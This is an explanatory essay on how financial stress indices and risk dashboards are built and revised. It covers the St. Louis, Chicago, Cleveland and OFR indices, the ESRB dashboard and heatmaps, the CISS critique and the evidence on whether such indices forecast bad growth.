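The St. Louis index's past readings can change even though it is made entirely of market prices, which are final once a trade has happened. A FRED Blog post compares ten vintages of the index, each of which is the complete series as it stood on a particular date. Stress in 1996 was below normal in the March 2010 vintage but above normal in more recent ones, up to April 2019.

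The 2010 vintage covered 16 years and ended soon after the worst crisis in the sample, which had raised the average. The next nine years were calmer than average by the index's own measure, so they lowered the average and probably helped move the 1996 readings above it. The weights also changed because the correlations among the 18 series had changed.

Past readings change very little from week to week. On 1 April 2026, FRED's *St. Louis Fed Financial Stress Index (STLFSI4)* page showed −0.3680 for the week ending 20 March. By 22 April, the sample of almost 1,700 weeks had grown by three, and FRED showed −0.3661 for the same week. A change of 0.0019 is too small to affect anyone's decisions, but such changes accumulate over the years, and readings close to zero can change sign.

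The Chicago index shows a larger gap between the readings people could have seen at the time and those now on record. Official vintages go back only to May 2011, so *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth* (Amburgey and McCracken, 2022) reconstructs 1,220 weekly vintages for 1988 to 2011, using up to 92 of the index's 105 series. For 2 June 2000, shortly after technology shares had begun to fall, the reconstruction gives 0.51, about half a standard deviation tighter than average. The 2021 vintage that the paper uses for comparison gives −0.06 for the same week.

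The two series have a correlation of 0.88 over the whole period, so the later record isn't very different, but it is smoother, with a variance of 0.24 against 0.40. Amburgey and McCracken think that later vintages smooth over turning points because a model estimated with data on what followed gives less weight to a sudden jump. Tests of whether an index predicts recessions therefore have look-ahead bias if they use the current vintage.

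### How the St. Louis index missed March 2020

New data and new weights explain the gradual revisions, but the largest revision came from a change of method. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread and share prices collapsed, the first version of the St. Louis index stood at about −0.1, which meant slightly less stress than average. On 26 March the St. Louis Fed replaced it with a second version, which stood at about 5.8. According to the FRED Blog, only the crisis of 2008–09 had produced higher values.

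The main difference between the versions is that the first used the levels of interest rates and share prices, while the second uses their daily changes. Since 1993 interest rates had mostly fallen and share prices had mostly risen. A standard deviation calculated from levels mostly reflects such trends, so it makes sudden moves look small. For example, if an interest rate drifts down from 6 to 1 per cent over 25 years and then drops by half a point in a week, that drop is small compared with the long decline, but about ten times a typical daily change of perhaps 0.05 points.

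The trend may also have changed what the index measured. In the 2010 version, Treasury yields had negative weights, so low yields counted as stress. On those weights alone, the very low rates of the following decade should have pushed the index up, but it stayed below zero from mid-2010 onward. The principal component may gradually have come to follow the long decline in interest rates, a large movement shared by many of the series. High rates would then have counted as stress. This would fit the revision of the readings for 1996, when rates were much higher, but confirming it would require the weights from later vintages. The blog post mentions only a subtle statistical bias and adds that the full answer is more complicated.

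There had been an earlier warning in August 2011, when the first version of the index stayed below zero even though the rating agency Standard and Poor's took away the top credit rating of the United States and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 2,000 points in two weeks. The second version, calculated afterwards, peaked at 1.2 for the same episode. The St. Louis Fed replaced the first method almost nine years later, after a much bigger shock.

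In the middle of March 2020, the published index was close to average. The current version shows a sharp spike that month, so anyone who downloads it today could easily conclude that it alerted people to the crash as it happened. James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, wrote in *What Do Financial Conditions Indexes Tell Us?* (2023) that the index had risen above 5 that month and so "did what it was supposed to do", which is true of the current version.

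### What happened when a reference rate disappeared

Events outside the St. Louis Fed prompted the next two revisions. Two of the 18 series relied on LIBOR, the rate at which large banks said they could borrow from each other without collateral. Some banks had tried to manipulate it, and regulators were phasing it out. In January 2022 the St. Louis Fed switched to SOFR, which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities.

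SOFR begins only in 2018, so staff estimated the relationship between SOFR and LIBOR spreads from 2018 to 2021 and used it to calculate what the SOFR spreads would have been in earlier years. The FRED Blog's *The St. Louis Fed's Financial Stress Index, version 3.0* (2022) reports that the second and third versions of the index had a correlation of about 0.99, and presents this as a reason for confidence.

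The agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because 16 of the 18 series were the same in both. For roughly 24 of the 28 years, the two new series were calculated from the old ones, so they could hardly differ from them. Only the data since 2018 tested the new rate, and those data ended before the Federal Reserve began its rapid interest rate increases of 2022.

Those increases exposed a problem with the new series, which used the average of SOFR over the past 90 days. If the overnight rate rises steadily by 1.5 percentage points every 90 days, that average is 0.75 points below today's rate. The yield on a three-month Treasury bill is about 0.75 points above today's rate, because it reflects the rates investors expect over the next three months. Subtracting the bill yield from the average gives a gap of about −1.5 points, which the index counts as lower stress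 even though credit risk hasn't changed.

Version 3 did show very little stress. It reached a record low of −1.887 on 12 August 2022, according to CEIC's *United States Financial Stress Index*, a data provider's copy of the series. Kliesen, McCracken and colleagues (2022) had already reported on 24 May, in *What Are Financial Market Stress Indexes Showing?*, that the index was diverging from others, apparently because of the new rate. Version 4, which uses a forward-looking SOFR, followed on 10 November. Flaws in just two of the 18 series caused the two versions to diverge. In *The St. Louis Fed's Financial Stress Index, version 4*, staff reported that their correlation was 0.993 up to late January 2022 and 0.526 after that.

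The OFR had more to replace, since all seven indicators in its funding group depended on LIBOR or other rates that were ending. Bejarano (2023), in *The Transition to Alternative Reference Rates in the OFR Financial Stress Index*, points out that SOFR is based on secured loans and so lacks LIBOR's credit risk. In March 2020, LIBOR rose for a while as SOFR fell, because lenders worried about banks while safe rates were dropping. For two of the US measures, he therefore used the rate on commercial paper issued by financial firms, which is short-term unsecured debt.

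Some of the new series began only in November 2021, so they were too short to estimate weights from alone. Bejarano's method still uses the old indicators' data from before 2022 to estimate the weights, but only current indicators enter the daily sum. Readings from before 1 January 2022 do not change. The paper dates from June 2023, so the OFR presumably recalculated the readings for the months between January 2022 and then, which would be an exception to its rule.

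### The Cleveland index and what its users could have noticed

The Cleveland Fed had a daily stress index. In *The Cleveland Financial Stress Index* (2012), its staff divided the scale into four grades and suggested that reaching a threshold could trigger a supervisory response, such as more frequent monitoring or higher capital requirements. At the time, the index covered credit, shares, foreign exchange and lending between banks, and the Cleveland Fed later added real estate and securitisation (bundling loans into securities and selling them).

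In May 2016 the Cleveland Fed discovered errors that had overstated stress in those two added markets. It suspended the index and promised a simpler, more robust version by the end of the year, but after reviewing the model it discontinued the index. By then other work depended on the index, and the bank has attached a warning to the 2012 article and to later research that used the data, including *Evaluating the Information Value for Measures of Systemic Conditions*.

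The Cleveland index's final reading, for 5 May 2016, was 1.47, which FRED's notes on the index place in the third grade, "moderate stress". The St. Louis index was below zero at the time. A user comparing the two would have noticed the discrepancy but couldn't have told from it which index was wrong. The St. Louis index was then in its first version, which had its own defect that made it understate stress. In 2012, the Cleveland staff had also offered a harmless explanation for such differences, which was that each index emphasises different parts of the financial system.

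The components gave a better clue. FRED published them daily, and in *Contributions to the Cleveland Financial Stress Index* the securitisation market stood at 18.97 on that last day, compared with 10.60 for credit markets and 17.39 for stock market crashes. The spread on asset-backed securities, a direct measure of what investors charged for holding such bonds, accounted for only 1.41 of the securitisation figure. A careful user could have asked what made up the other 17.56.

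Asking that question would have led an outsider to the right market, but it would not have proved an error. As *Tracking Recent Levels of Financial Stress* (2013) notes, the Cleveland Fed reported these components in levels, not as distances from their averages. A value of 18.97 might have been normal for securitisation, so only the component's history could show whether it was high. Even an unusually high value could have reflected real trouble in that market rather than an error. To tell which, an outsider would have needed the underlying data and the code, or independent evidence about the state of the market.

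The 2012 article placed the index's peak before Lehman's failure in September 2008, whereas the 2013 commentary placed it in December 2008. Adding two markets could legitimately have moved the peak, but a shift of at least two months in the date of the worst stress in the sample should have made users ask how much the result depended on the new components.

The St. Louis failures were easier to spot from the inputs. The VIX, one of the 18 series, rose from 15 in mid-February 2020 to 75 in mid-March, while the index stayed near its average. With the 2010 weights, a rise of five standard deviations in the VIX would have added only 0.55 to the index, so the index could stay low while one of its best-known inputs was extreme. In 2022, many users wrote to ask why the index was so low when other measures showed tighter conditions, and the staff traced the problem to the new reference rate.

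Readers can also use published weights to check an index. The St. Louis appendix of 2010 gives the yield on high-yield corporate bonds a weight of 0.108, the ten-year Treasury yield −0.092, and the gap between them −0.116. The appendix defines the gap as the corporate yield minus the Treasury yield, so its weight must be positive. A series' weight in a principal component is proportional to its covariance with the index, and if the corporate yield rises with the index while the Treasury yield falls, the gap must rise too. Either the minus sign is a misprint or staff subtracted the corporate yield from the Treasury yield instead, which would not affect the index.

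Bullard, writing about how to judge monetary policy, thought that looking at the components one by one could be at least as instructive as combining them. The Cleveland case supports him only in part, because the figures for real estate and securitisation were wrong. The components showed users which market produced the high reading, but users needed separate data on that market to check whether the reading was accurate.

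## How are heatmaps and risk dashboards built?

A dashboard shows its indicators separately, so readers can weigh them for themselves, whereas the designers of an index must decide how much weight to give each market. A dashboard's designers still have to choose the indicators and, if they colour them, decide which readings are dangerous. The ESRB publishes plain charts, while staff at the OFR and the Federal Reserve have built heatmaps that colour every reading by a fixed rule.

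### What the ESRB's dashboard contains

The issue that the ESRB (2026) produced on 12 June has 71 numbered indicators, spread over 90 charts in eight sections:

| Section | Examples |
|---|---|
| Interlinkages and composite measures | CISS; banks' lending to other sectors |
| Macro risk | Credit-to-GDP gap; unemployment; government debt |
| Credit risk | Growth of loans to households; over- or undervaluation of housing |
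| Funding and liquidity | Interbank interest rate spread; banks' loans relative to deposits |
| Market risk | Share prices relative to earnings; exchange rate volatility |
| Profitability and solvency | Banks' return on equity; insurers' solvency ratios |
| Structural risk | Size and leverage of the banking sector; assets of investment funds |
| Central counterparties | Money set aside against a default; concentration |

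The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between the ratio of private debt to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. A central counterparty is a firm that steps between the buyer and the seller in a trade and covers the loss if either fails to pay.

The CISS is the first chart. The second shows the estimated probability that two or more large banks, or two or more governments, will default within a year. The estimate comes from the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against default. The ESRB does not combine the charts into an overall score.

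According to a disclaimer on its cover, the dashboard is "not an early-warning system" and users should not rely on it for "any mechanical form of inference". They should not conclude, for instance, that a crisis is near because a debt ratio has passed a certain level. Although the ESRB (2026), in its guide to the indicators, credits the credit-to-GDP gap with giving an early warning of credit bubbles, one such indicator is not a warning system. A system would also need thresholds, and a record of how often crossing them had been followed by a crisis or had been a false alarm.

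According to the guide, the ESRB selects indicators that matter for macroprudential policy, have available data and, where possible, are forward-looking. The need for data leaves gaps. None of the 71 indicators measures cyber risk, yet on 25 June 2026, less than two weeks after the dashboard's production date, the ESRB adopted a warning about cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI models, according to its *Warnings* page.

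Many of the indicators can signal danger whether they are high or low. Fast growth in lending may mean that banks are lending to people who can't repay, while slow growth may mean that banks are too weak to support the economy. Low lending margins, the difference between what banks charge on new loans and what they pay on deposits, can encourage excessive borrowing and undermine the banks' own business, while high margins can shut smaller companies out of credit. Supervisors can plot such an indicator on a chart without deciding which direction is dangerous, but they have to decide before they can colour it red on a heatmap.

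The dashboard also mixes measures of stress, such as the interbank spread, with measures of vulnerability, such as the credit-to-GDP gap. The ESRB doesn't average across indicators, so the two can't cancel out the way they partly did in the OFR's first heatmap, but readers have to weigh 90 charts themselves.

For banks and insurers, many of the charts show the median firm and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of firms. This is more informative than a sector-wide average, but it doesn't show how bad conditions are in the weakest quarter of firms, where trouble is most likely to start.

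The figures for central counterparties need particular caution because the ESRB has not verified them and cannot rule out errors. They come from the firms' own publications and cover 20 firms, seven of them outside the EU.

### The colour code that the law asks for

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which established the ESRB, requires it to develop "a common set of quantitative and qualitative indicators (risk dashboard)" together with the EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. In practice, nearly all the dashboard's indicators are quantitative. The closest to a qualitative indicator is a survey of banks on whether they have tightened their lending standards, and the dashboard charts the results as a net percentage of banks.

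A separate article of the regulation requires the ESRB to develop a colour-coded system for different levels of risk, to raise awareness of risks and help rank them. Once the criteria for these levels exist, the ESRB's warnings and recommendations are to state, where appropriate, which category a risk belongs to. The colour coding therefore applies to warnings and recommendations, and the law doesn't require it in the dashboard.

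Two years after the ESRB began work, the colour-coded system for risks did not exist. Constâncio, Ingves and Sapir (2013), in *Contribution to the Review of the ESRB*, explained that the ESRB had given priority to the dashboard, first published in September 2012, because a colour code raised analytical difficulties. They also found the law unclear and asked legislators to say whether the colours should make risks easier to assess or easier to communicate. They suggested that the ESRB could meanwhile start with a note explaining how it would select a colour.

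The legislators amended the regulation in 2019 and 2025 but left the paragraph on colours unchanged. The ESRB does not appear to have ever used such a code. Its *Warnings* page summarises the warnings it has published since 2016, including 18 to individual countries about housing markets, and none of the summaries mentions a colour or a risk category. The full texts could contain more, but a code meant to raise awareness is unlikely to be missing from every summary.

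The ESRB rates risks in words. For example, it called the risk of a disorderly market correction "severe". But the dashboard's disclaimer rules out deriving such a rating mechanically from the charts.

### How the OFR chose 58 indicators

The OFR's heatmap of 2017 shows what it takes to assign colours by rule. McLaughlin and colleagues document each step and many of the alternatives that staff rejected. The staff began with more than 200 possible indicators from research and from other institutions' monitors, and sorted them into six categories: macroeconomic, market, credit, solvency and leverage, funding and liquidity, and contagion. They then applied these criteria:

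- The indicator measures a potential vulnerability of the US financial system, including one that originates abroad.
- It varies over time, and has no trend, shift or break that something other than the vulnerability could plausibly have caused.
- Its data cover at least two US recessions and expansions, starting with the recession of 2001.
- If several indicators measure the same vulnerability, the one that gives the earliest signal has priority.
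- The whole set covers all six categories and all major parts of the financial system, as far as the data allow.

The rule on trends matters because the heatmap compares each indicator only with its own past. Total household debt in dollars, for example, grows with prices and population, so it would be red in nearly every recent quarter and green in nearly every early one, whatever the risk. Debt relative to income is better, but it can also rise for decades. Staff then have to decide whether the rise is itself the vulnerability or has a harmless cause.

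Statistical tests aren't enough to make that decision. The OFR staff ran standard tests of whether each series fluctuates around a stable level, and tried transforming the series that failed. Many transformations removed or distorted useful signals, so the staff judged each trend individually. A formula assigns the colours, but the staff's judgement determined which series the formula could use.

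The staff used no data from before 1990, because interstate banking, derivatives and changes in banks' business had since transformed the financial system. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that no single year marks the change. A series of the minimum length covered two recessions, only the second of which came with a major financial crisis.

The criteria exclude some well-known dangers. Hedge fund leverage was left out because there was too little data on it, although OFR staff later cited the growth of these funds as a risk. Many operational risks, such as computer failures, are left out because they need a qualitative assessment.

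The risk of runs on money market funds was missing for a different reason. These funds hold short-term debt, and investors treat them much like bank accounts, so many may try to withdraw at once. This risk comes from how the funds work and changes little from year to year. This kind of heatmap tracks changes, so it can't show a risk that is always present, however serious.

### From a rank to a colour

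The scoring has two steps. Staff rank all the quarterly readings of an indicator from the lowest potential vulnerability to the highest, and divide each rank by the number of readings:

percentile = rank ÷ n

They then divide the percentiles into six equal bands, each with its own colour, from green for the lowest to red for the highest.

Suppose an indicator has 108 quarterly readings (27 years of data) and the latest has rank 96. Its percentile is 96 ÷ 108 = 0.889. The red band contains everything above 5/6, or 0.833, so the reading is red. The 18 readings with ranks 91 to 108 are all red.

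That colour can change later, because the ranking always uses all the data available. If the next 12 quarters are all worse, the reading keeps its rank of 96, but now out of 120 readings, so its percentile falls to 0.80 and it drops out of the red band. If they are all milder, its rank rises to 108 and its percentile to 0.90, so it stays red.

McLaughlin and colleagues accepted these revisions for two reasons. First, using the same benchmark for every quarter keeps any two quarters comparable. Second, some indicators have too little early data to score each quarter against only earlier quarters, the approach the daily CISS uses to avoid hindsight.

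The OFR considered scoring each reading by its distance from the mean or median, and giving the colours unequal shares of the past readings. Several combinations gave timely signals and enough variation, so the staff chose the easiest to explain. They had no strong theoretical or empirical reason to put the boundaries between colours anywhere else.

A red reading therefore means only that the indicator is in the highest sixth of its own history. Every indicator spends a sixth of its quarters in the red band, even if it has never come near a dangerous level. With 58 indicators, about ten are red in an average quarter, so only a much higher count suggests that something unusual is happening.

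McLaughlin and colleagues regard this guaranteed variation as a strength, since a heatmap that was always red or orange would give poor warning. But it also means that red readings will appear during a long period without serious danger. If the whole system became permanently more fragile, the number of red readings would still be limited, because the new conditions would gradually become the standard of comparison.

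The heatmap's first indicator, for core inflation (which excludes food and energy prices), shows how much interpretation a colour needs. Because inflation can be too high or too low, the OFR measures its distance from 2 per cent in either direction. Between the first and second quarters of 2017, the indicator changed from light green, the second-lowest band, to dark yellow, the third-highest.

The colour couldn't show users which way inflation had moved. OFR staff looked into it and found that inflation had fallen further below 2 per cent, while expectations of future inflation had stayed close to 2 per cent. They still saw some risk of a sudden shift, because inflation was low at a time of full employment.

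### Why the OFR settled for a plain average

The OFR also gives each of the six categories a colour. For every quarter, it averages the percentiles of all the indicators in the category. It then ranks these quarterly averages and divides them into six equal bands, as it does for single indicators. It skips quarters in which any indicator has no data, because an average over a different set of indicators would not be comparable. The category's record therefore begins when the indicator with the shortest history does.

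Averaging weakens the signal from an indicator that is high while the others are low. To counter this, OFR staff tried adding one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the indicators are, or a fraction of one to the average. These methods gave earlier signals of the vulnerabilities known to have existed before the 2007–09 crisis.

The table below uses invented percentiles for a category of three indicators to show why that worked and what was wrong with it. The last column is the root mean square, another method the OFR considered, which squares the percentiles, averages the squares and takes the square root.

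| Percentiles | Plain average | Average plus one standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the top row, one indicator is near its record high and the other two are low. This could be the early stage of a boom, when house prices have already risen but banks still look sound. The plain average is an unremarkable 0.52, but the version with the standard deviation is 0.82.

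The other two rows show the flaw. When all three indicators are at 0.90, there is no spread, so nothing is added, and the score is lower than in the middle row, where one indicator is still fairly low. If the third indicator in the middle row rose from 0.40 to 1.00, the score would fall from 1.08 to 1.00, even though the category had become more vulnerable.

McLaughlin and colleagues considered this unacceptable because they thought a state in which most or all indicators are high should cause more concern than one in which only some are. They chose the plain average, knowing that it would dilute the signal from a single high indicator. Their reasoning resembles that behind the CISS, which is highest when stress is widespread.

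The root mean square looks like a compromise, because it gives extra weight to high readings and still rises whenever any indicator rises. But the OFR found that it gave no consistently earlier warning than the plain average. This is not very surprising, because the averages are then ranked again. Only their order affects the colours, and the two methods probably put most quarters in much the same order.

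The second ranking can also mislead readers who look only at the category. Suppose the indicators in a category seldom peak together, so their average rarely exceeds 0.65. If all of them were at 0.70 in one quarter, their average would be among the highest on record, and the category would be red even though none of its indicators were. McLaughlin and colleagues warn that readers should always look at a category's score together with its indicators.

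### How the Federal Reserve and the IMF assign colours

Staff at the Federal Reserve built a similar heatmap with different methods. *Mapping Heat in the U.S. Financial System* (Aikman, Kiley and colleagues, 2015) first combines 44 indicators into components, such as housing valuations or bank leverage, and then combines the components into three categories: valuations and risk appetite, borrowing outside the financial sector, and weaknesses within it. The 2017 journal version has 46 indicators. The table compares the 2015 version with the OFR's heatmap.

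| Choice | OFR | Federal Reserve staff, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 58 in six categories | 44 in 14 components and three categories |
| Series with a trend | Excluded if the trend could plausibly have another cause | Can be measured from a ten-year moving average |
| Common scale | Rank in the indicator's own history | Standard deviations from the average or trend, later rescaled to between 0 and 1 |
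| Colours | Six equal bands | Continuous scale from blue through green and yellow to red |
| Score for the whole system | None | Yes |

To rescale a component, Aikman and colleagues estimated a smooth curve for the distribution of its past values and calculated the share of that distribution below the current value. A score of 0.9 means that about 90 per cent of the component's past values were lower. This is close to a smoothed version of the OFR's ranking and has the same drawback that new data can change every past score.

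The two heatmaps differ more in how they handle trends. The Federal Reserve staff measure indicators from a moving average, which lets them keep series that the OFR would have to exclude but eventually makes a lasting change look normal. Suppose a leverage indicator has long been at 10, jumps to 15 and stays there. If the moving average covers the previous ten years, the indicator is 5 above it just after the jump and 2.5 above it five years later. After ten years the two are level, and banks would appear no more vulnerable than before the jump.

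Even without such a jump, the choice of benchmark can determine the colour. At the end of 2014 the heatmap showed little vulnerability overall, partly because leverage and reliance on short-term funding were low in the financial sector. Aikman and colleagues point out that they were low compared with the previous 25 years, which included the mid-2000s, when many financial firms borrowed heavily and for short terms. They concede that the result might have been less reassuring if leverage had been compared with a level judged to be safe.

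A line chart of all 14 components was, in the staff's words, "a tangled mess", because the components rise and fall at different times. Stacking them as coloured rows makes it easy to see when several were high together. In the late 1990s, the row for share valuations is red, while the other rows range from blue to orange.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) combines data with staff judgement to set the colours in its global map of financial stability. McLaughlin and colleagues quote a 2010 IMF paper according to which the final position of each risk on the map reflects "the best judgment of IMF staff". The colours in the OFR and Federal Reserve heatmaps come from the data alone, so they may differ from what the staff believe.

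Staff can use judgement in cases that a ranking handles badly, such as a danger that never changes or a benchmark period that was itself unsafe. But outsiders can't recalculate the result, or tell whether a colour changed because the data changed or because the staff changed their minds. The members of a large body also have to agree on each colour. The ESRB brings together more than 70 authorities, which may be another reason why its colour code never appeared.

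### The small indices inside a heatmap

In practice, dashboards and composite indices overlap. The ESRB's dashboard opens with two composite measures, and each of the OFR's six category scores is a small, equally weighted index. The Federal Reserve staff's heatmap has an index for each of its 14 components and three categories, and its top row is an index of the whole system's vulnerability.

The choice of weights matters in these small indices, as it does in the large ones. The Federal Reserve staff give each of the 14 components an equal share in the overall index, but the components contain different numbers of indicators. Each of the two share valuation indicators therefore makes up 1/28 of the average behind the index, while each of the five home mortgage indicators makes up only 1/70. A share valuation indicator has two and a half times the weight of a mortgage indicator purely because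 of how the staff grouped them.

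## Do stress indices warn of a crisis or only record it?

In June 2007, shortly before Europe's money markets seized up, the CISS stood at 0.0818 on its scale from 0 to 1. It was at 0.7091 in September 2008, after Lehman's failure, and peaked at 0.8391 that December. The economist Jon Danielsson cites these readings in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator* (2017) and argues that the index is always wrong because it is too low before a crisis and too high after one.

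### The dam and the flood

The lowest readings in the series at that time came in the five years before the crisis, when banks were taking the risks that later ruined many of them. Danielsson compares the financial system to a dam, which is most at risk just before it bursts and can't burst again afterwards. On this view, the index's peak in December 2008 is an error. He also argues that the ECB could save money by subscribing to the *Financial Times* instead, because newspapers and the index react to market prices at about the same time.

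The index's designers intended it to measure systemic stress, which Chavleishvili and Kremer call an "ex post measure of systemic risk", meaning the degree to which the risk has already materialised on a given day. The dam comparison works if the index is supposed to measure risk, but in Danielsson's terms this index measures the flood. Flood water should be highest after the dam has burst, and in December 2008 the recession still had months to run.

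Danielsson anticipated this defence. He acknowledges that the CISS is not supposed to predict crises, and asks what else it is good for. He was especially worried that authorities would use it to set bank capital buffers. The best answer is that, unlike newspapers, the index applies the same rule every day and covers several markets at once. Economists' lists of crises are slower and coarser. Laeven and Valencia mark whole years as crisis years or not. Romer and Romer grade distress from 0 to 15, but base their grades on a twice-yearly OECD report. A daily index can date the start and end of an episode much more precisely.

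The index doesn't necessarily rise before a crisis reaches the news, though. On 28 February 2020, Covid-19 was already spreading in Europe and share prices had been falling for a week, yet Chavleishvili and Kremer describe the US indicators on that day as mixed across markets and "overall very benign". By 31 March, 14 of the 15 had jumped towards their historical highs. The exception was the valuation of non-financial companies relative to their book value. The index therefore recorded the panic well but gave little warning of it at the end of February.

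### How much do the decimals mean?

Danielsson also complains that the ECB published the CISS to four decimal places, which suggests a very accurate measurement, but gave no margin of error. The index was 0.1844 the week before the Brexit referendum of June 2016 and 0.3198 the day after the vote. He points out that if the readings had a standard deviation of 0.1, this jump would not be statistically significant. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the Brexit reading could not be distinguished from that of December 2008.

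These standard deviations are hypothetical, and it is not obvious what the real one would measure. The same prices and formula always give the same number. The uncertainty comes from the design, because other reasonable indicators or settings would have given a different number. In Holló and colleagues' recalculation, which measured part of this uncertainty, later data moved readings by at most 0.076. The Brexit jump of 0.135 is well above that, so it probably wasn't just a result of the sample used. But this check varied only the data used for the ranking, not the choice of indicators.

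He has a stronger case when he asks what the distances between readings mean. On the published scale, the Brexit jump (0.135) is about as large as the rise from September to December 2008 (0.130). On Kremer's square-root scale, which keeps all readings in the same order, the Brexit jump is 0.136 and the 2008 rise is only 0.074. The theory gives no reason to prefer either scale, so readers can trust the ranking of two clearly different readings more than the size of the gap between them.

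### A test for unusual stress

Four years after Danielsson's critique, Chavleishvili and Kremer proposed a test of whether a reading is higher than one would expect in normal times. It uses a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a statistic could vary by repeatedly drawing at random from the data. The test starts from the 225 products that the CISS averages each day:

1. Choose a period of normal stress. For the United States, they chose 1 January 1992 to 29 December 2006.
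2. For each day in that period, subtract the index from each of the 225 products. The remainders show how unevenly stress was spread that day.
3. Draw remainders at random, add them to that day's index and average the results, which gives a simulated index. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the value that only 1 per cent of the day's simulated readings exceed, and average these values over all days in the period.

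In the 2021 draft, the procedure gives a threshold of 0.123 for the daily US index. The threshold is 0.115 at the 5 per cent level and 0.111 at the 10 per cent level. In the published 2025 article, Chavleishvili and Kremer keep the procedure and present the index as a test statistic for the hypothesis that there is no systemic stress.

The three thresholds are close together. If the simulated readings roughly follow a normal distribution, the thresholds imply that the index averaged about 0.096 in the normal period and that the simulated readings had a standard deviation of about 0.012. This standard deviation covers only the random drawing within each day, and leaves out the movement of the index from one month or year to the next, because step 4 averages over the days. The 0.123 threshold is therefore not the level that the index exceeded on 1 per cent of normal days, and the index may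 well have exceeded it more often.

The choice of period makes this likely. Chavleishvili and Kremer picked it by judgement, and it contains several episodes that they treat as stressful elsewhere in the paper. Their list of pronounced spikes includes the near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998 and the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The dot-com bust also falls within the period. Leaving out 1998 to 2002 would probably have lowered the threshold and put more days above it.

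The period also ends just before the crisis. 2006 counts as a normal year in this test, although the proposed market score in the OFR's vulnerability heatmap was at its maximum in every quarter that year. That is defensible, because the test concerns stress and there was little stress then. But a reading below 0.123 only means that stress is no higher than in a period when the worst financial crisis in decades was building up.

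The threshold seems to have some economic meaning. Chavleishvili and Kremer split the months from January 1980 to March 2020 into those above and below 0.123 and compared the index with US growth two months later. Higher stress went with lower growth above the threshold, but there was no visible relationship below it. Holló and colleagues had found a similar break for the euro area, where a jump in stress seriously harmed industrial production only if stress was already high. In Chavleishvili and Kremer's published article, every US recession coincided with high stress, but some periods of high stress came without a recession.

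This only partly answers Danielsson. The test can show that a reading is unusual, but it gives no margin of error and can't establish whether December 2008 was really worse than September. The threshold also doesn't apply to his figures, which come from the original euro area index. A reading of 0.08 on that index doesn't represent the same amount of stress as 0.08 on the daily US index.

### Do the indices help to forecast bad growth?

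An index that only records financial stress could still provide a useful warning if companies and households feel the damage some months later. Economists usually test this with growth-at-risk, the growth rate that the economy has a 5 per cent chance of falling below. They estimate it with quantile regressions, which can show whether financial conditions affect the worst outcomes more than typical outcomes.

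Judging such forecasts requires an asymmetric penalty. Suppose a model puts the 5th percentile of growth at −1 per cent. If growth turns out to be −3 per cent, the 2-point miss has a weight of 0.95, for a penalty of 1.9. If growth is +3 per cent, the 4-point gap has a weight of only 0.05, for a penalty of 0.2. A model therefore scores badly if it underestimates the risk of disaster, but also if it always forecasts disaster, because the small penalties add up.

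Amburgey and McCracken applied this to the Chicago Fed's index. They used the vintages they had reconstructed, so each forecast drew only on readings available at the time. Their baseline model predicts growth from the latest growth figure alone. Each forecast used at least 60 quarters of data. The table shows how adding the index changed the average penalty, with negative numbers meaning improvement.

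| Part of the growth distribution | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −46% | −47% |
| 10th percentile | −36% | −45% |
| Median | +10% | +9% |
| 95th percentile | +3% | +5% |

Only the improvements in the first two rows are statistically significant. The index helped estimate how bad things could get but did not help predict ordinary growth. Ahead of recessions, it outperformed the baseline at horizons of up to about a year. In a separate exercise, the real-time index gave some signal of the likelihood of a recession up to almost two years ahead.

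These are big gains, but they exclude the pandemic, when the models with the index did worse than the baseline. The baseline is also easy to beat because it uses only last quarter's growth. Forecasters know much more than that about the economy, and a financial index might only duplicate what they could learn from employment or business surveys.

In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested whether financial data give early warning of risks to growth. They condensed a large set of US monthly data into a global factor, which captures what real and financial series have in common, and a financial factor, which captures what only the financial series share. They made forecasts one and four quarters ahead for 1984 to 2019, with and without the financial factor, and found that including it improved the forecasts very little. None of the models predicted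 the Great Recession, and the estimated uncertainty about growth rose only after credit spreads had jumped at the end of 2008.

In a further exercise, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues estimated growth in the current quarter, starting in 2005 and updating their forecasts as each type of data came out. A model with no financial data did nearly as well as the others. This answers much of the objection that the earlier test was too strict because the global factor already contains financial data. Financial prices are available a day after the month ends and industrial production only after about 16 days, but some business surveys come out as early as financial prices. The speed advantage of a stress index therefore matters less than it seems.

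They conclude that investors don't anticipate the timing of a recession and price the risk only once they see it, which resembles Danielsson's verdict on the CISS. Early 2020 was a partial exception. The model with financial variables picked up the direction of the change sooner, though no model came close to predicting the size of the collapse. Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl had already found in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability* (2020) that credit spreads move with the worst growth outcomes but give limited advance information about them. All three also worked on the larger study, so this is not independent confirmation.

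Amburgey and McCracken wrote partly in reply to that earlier paper, but the two papers' findings conflict less than they appear to. The American results show that a financial index contains information about bad outcomes, but much of that information is also available from other timely data. How useful the index is therefore depends on what else a supervisor is watching. The Chicago index also covers more than stress, so its record may not apply to the CISS or the St. Louis index.

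The evidence on the CISS comes mainly from its designers. In quantile regressions in their 2025 article, Chavleishvili and Kremer found that it consistently outperformed other financial indicators for the worst growth outcomes. They also combined the daily index with quarterly growth data to estimate risks to growth in the current quarter, and this worked on data not used to fit the model. They claim "strong short-term predictive and nowcasting power", with larger effects when the economy is already doing badly. However, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues set a different test, and outperforming other financial indicators doesn't show what the CISS adds to a broad set of economic data.

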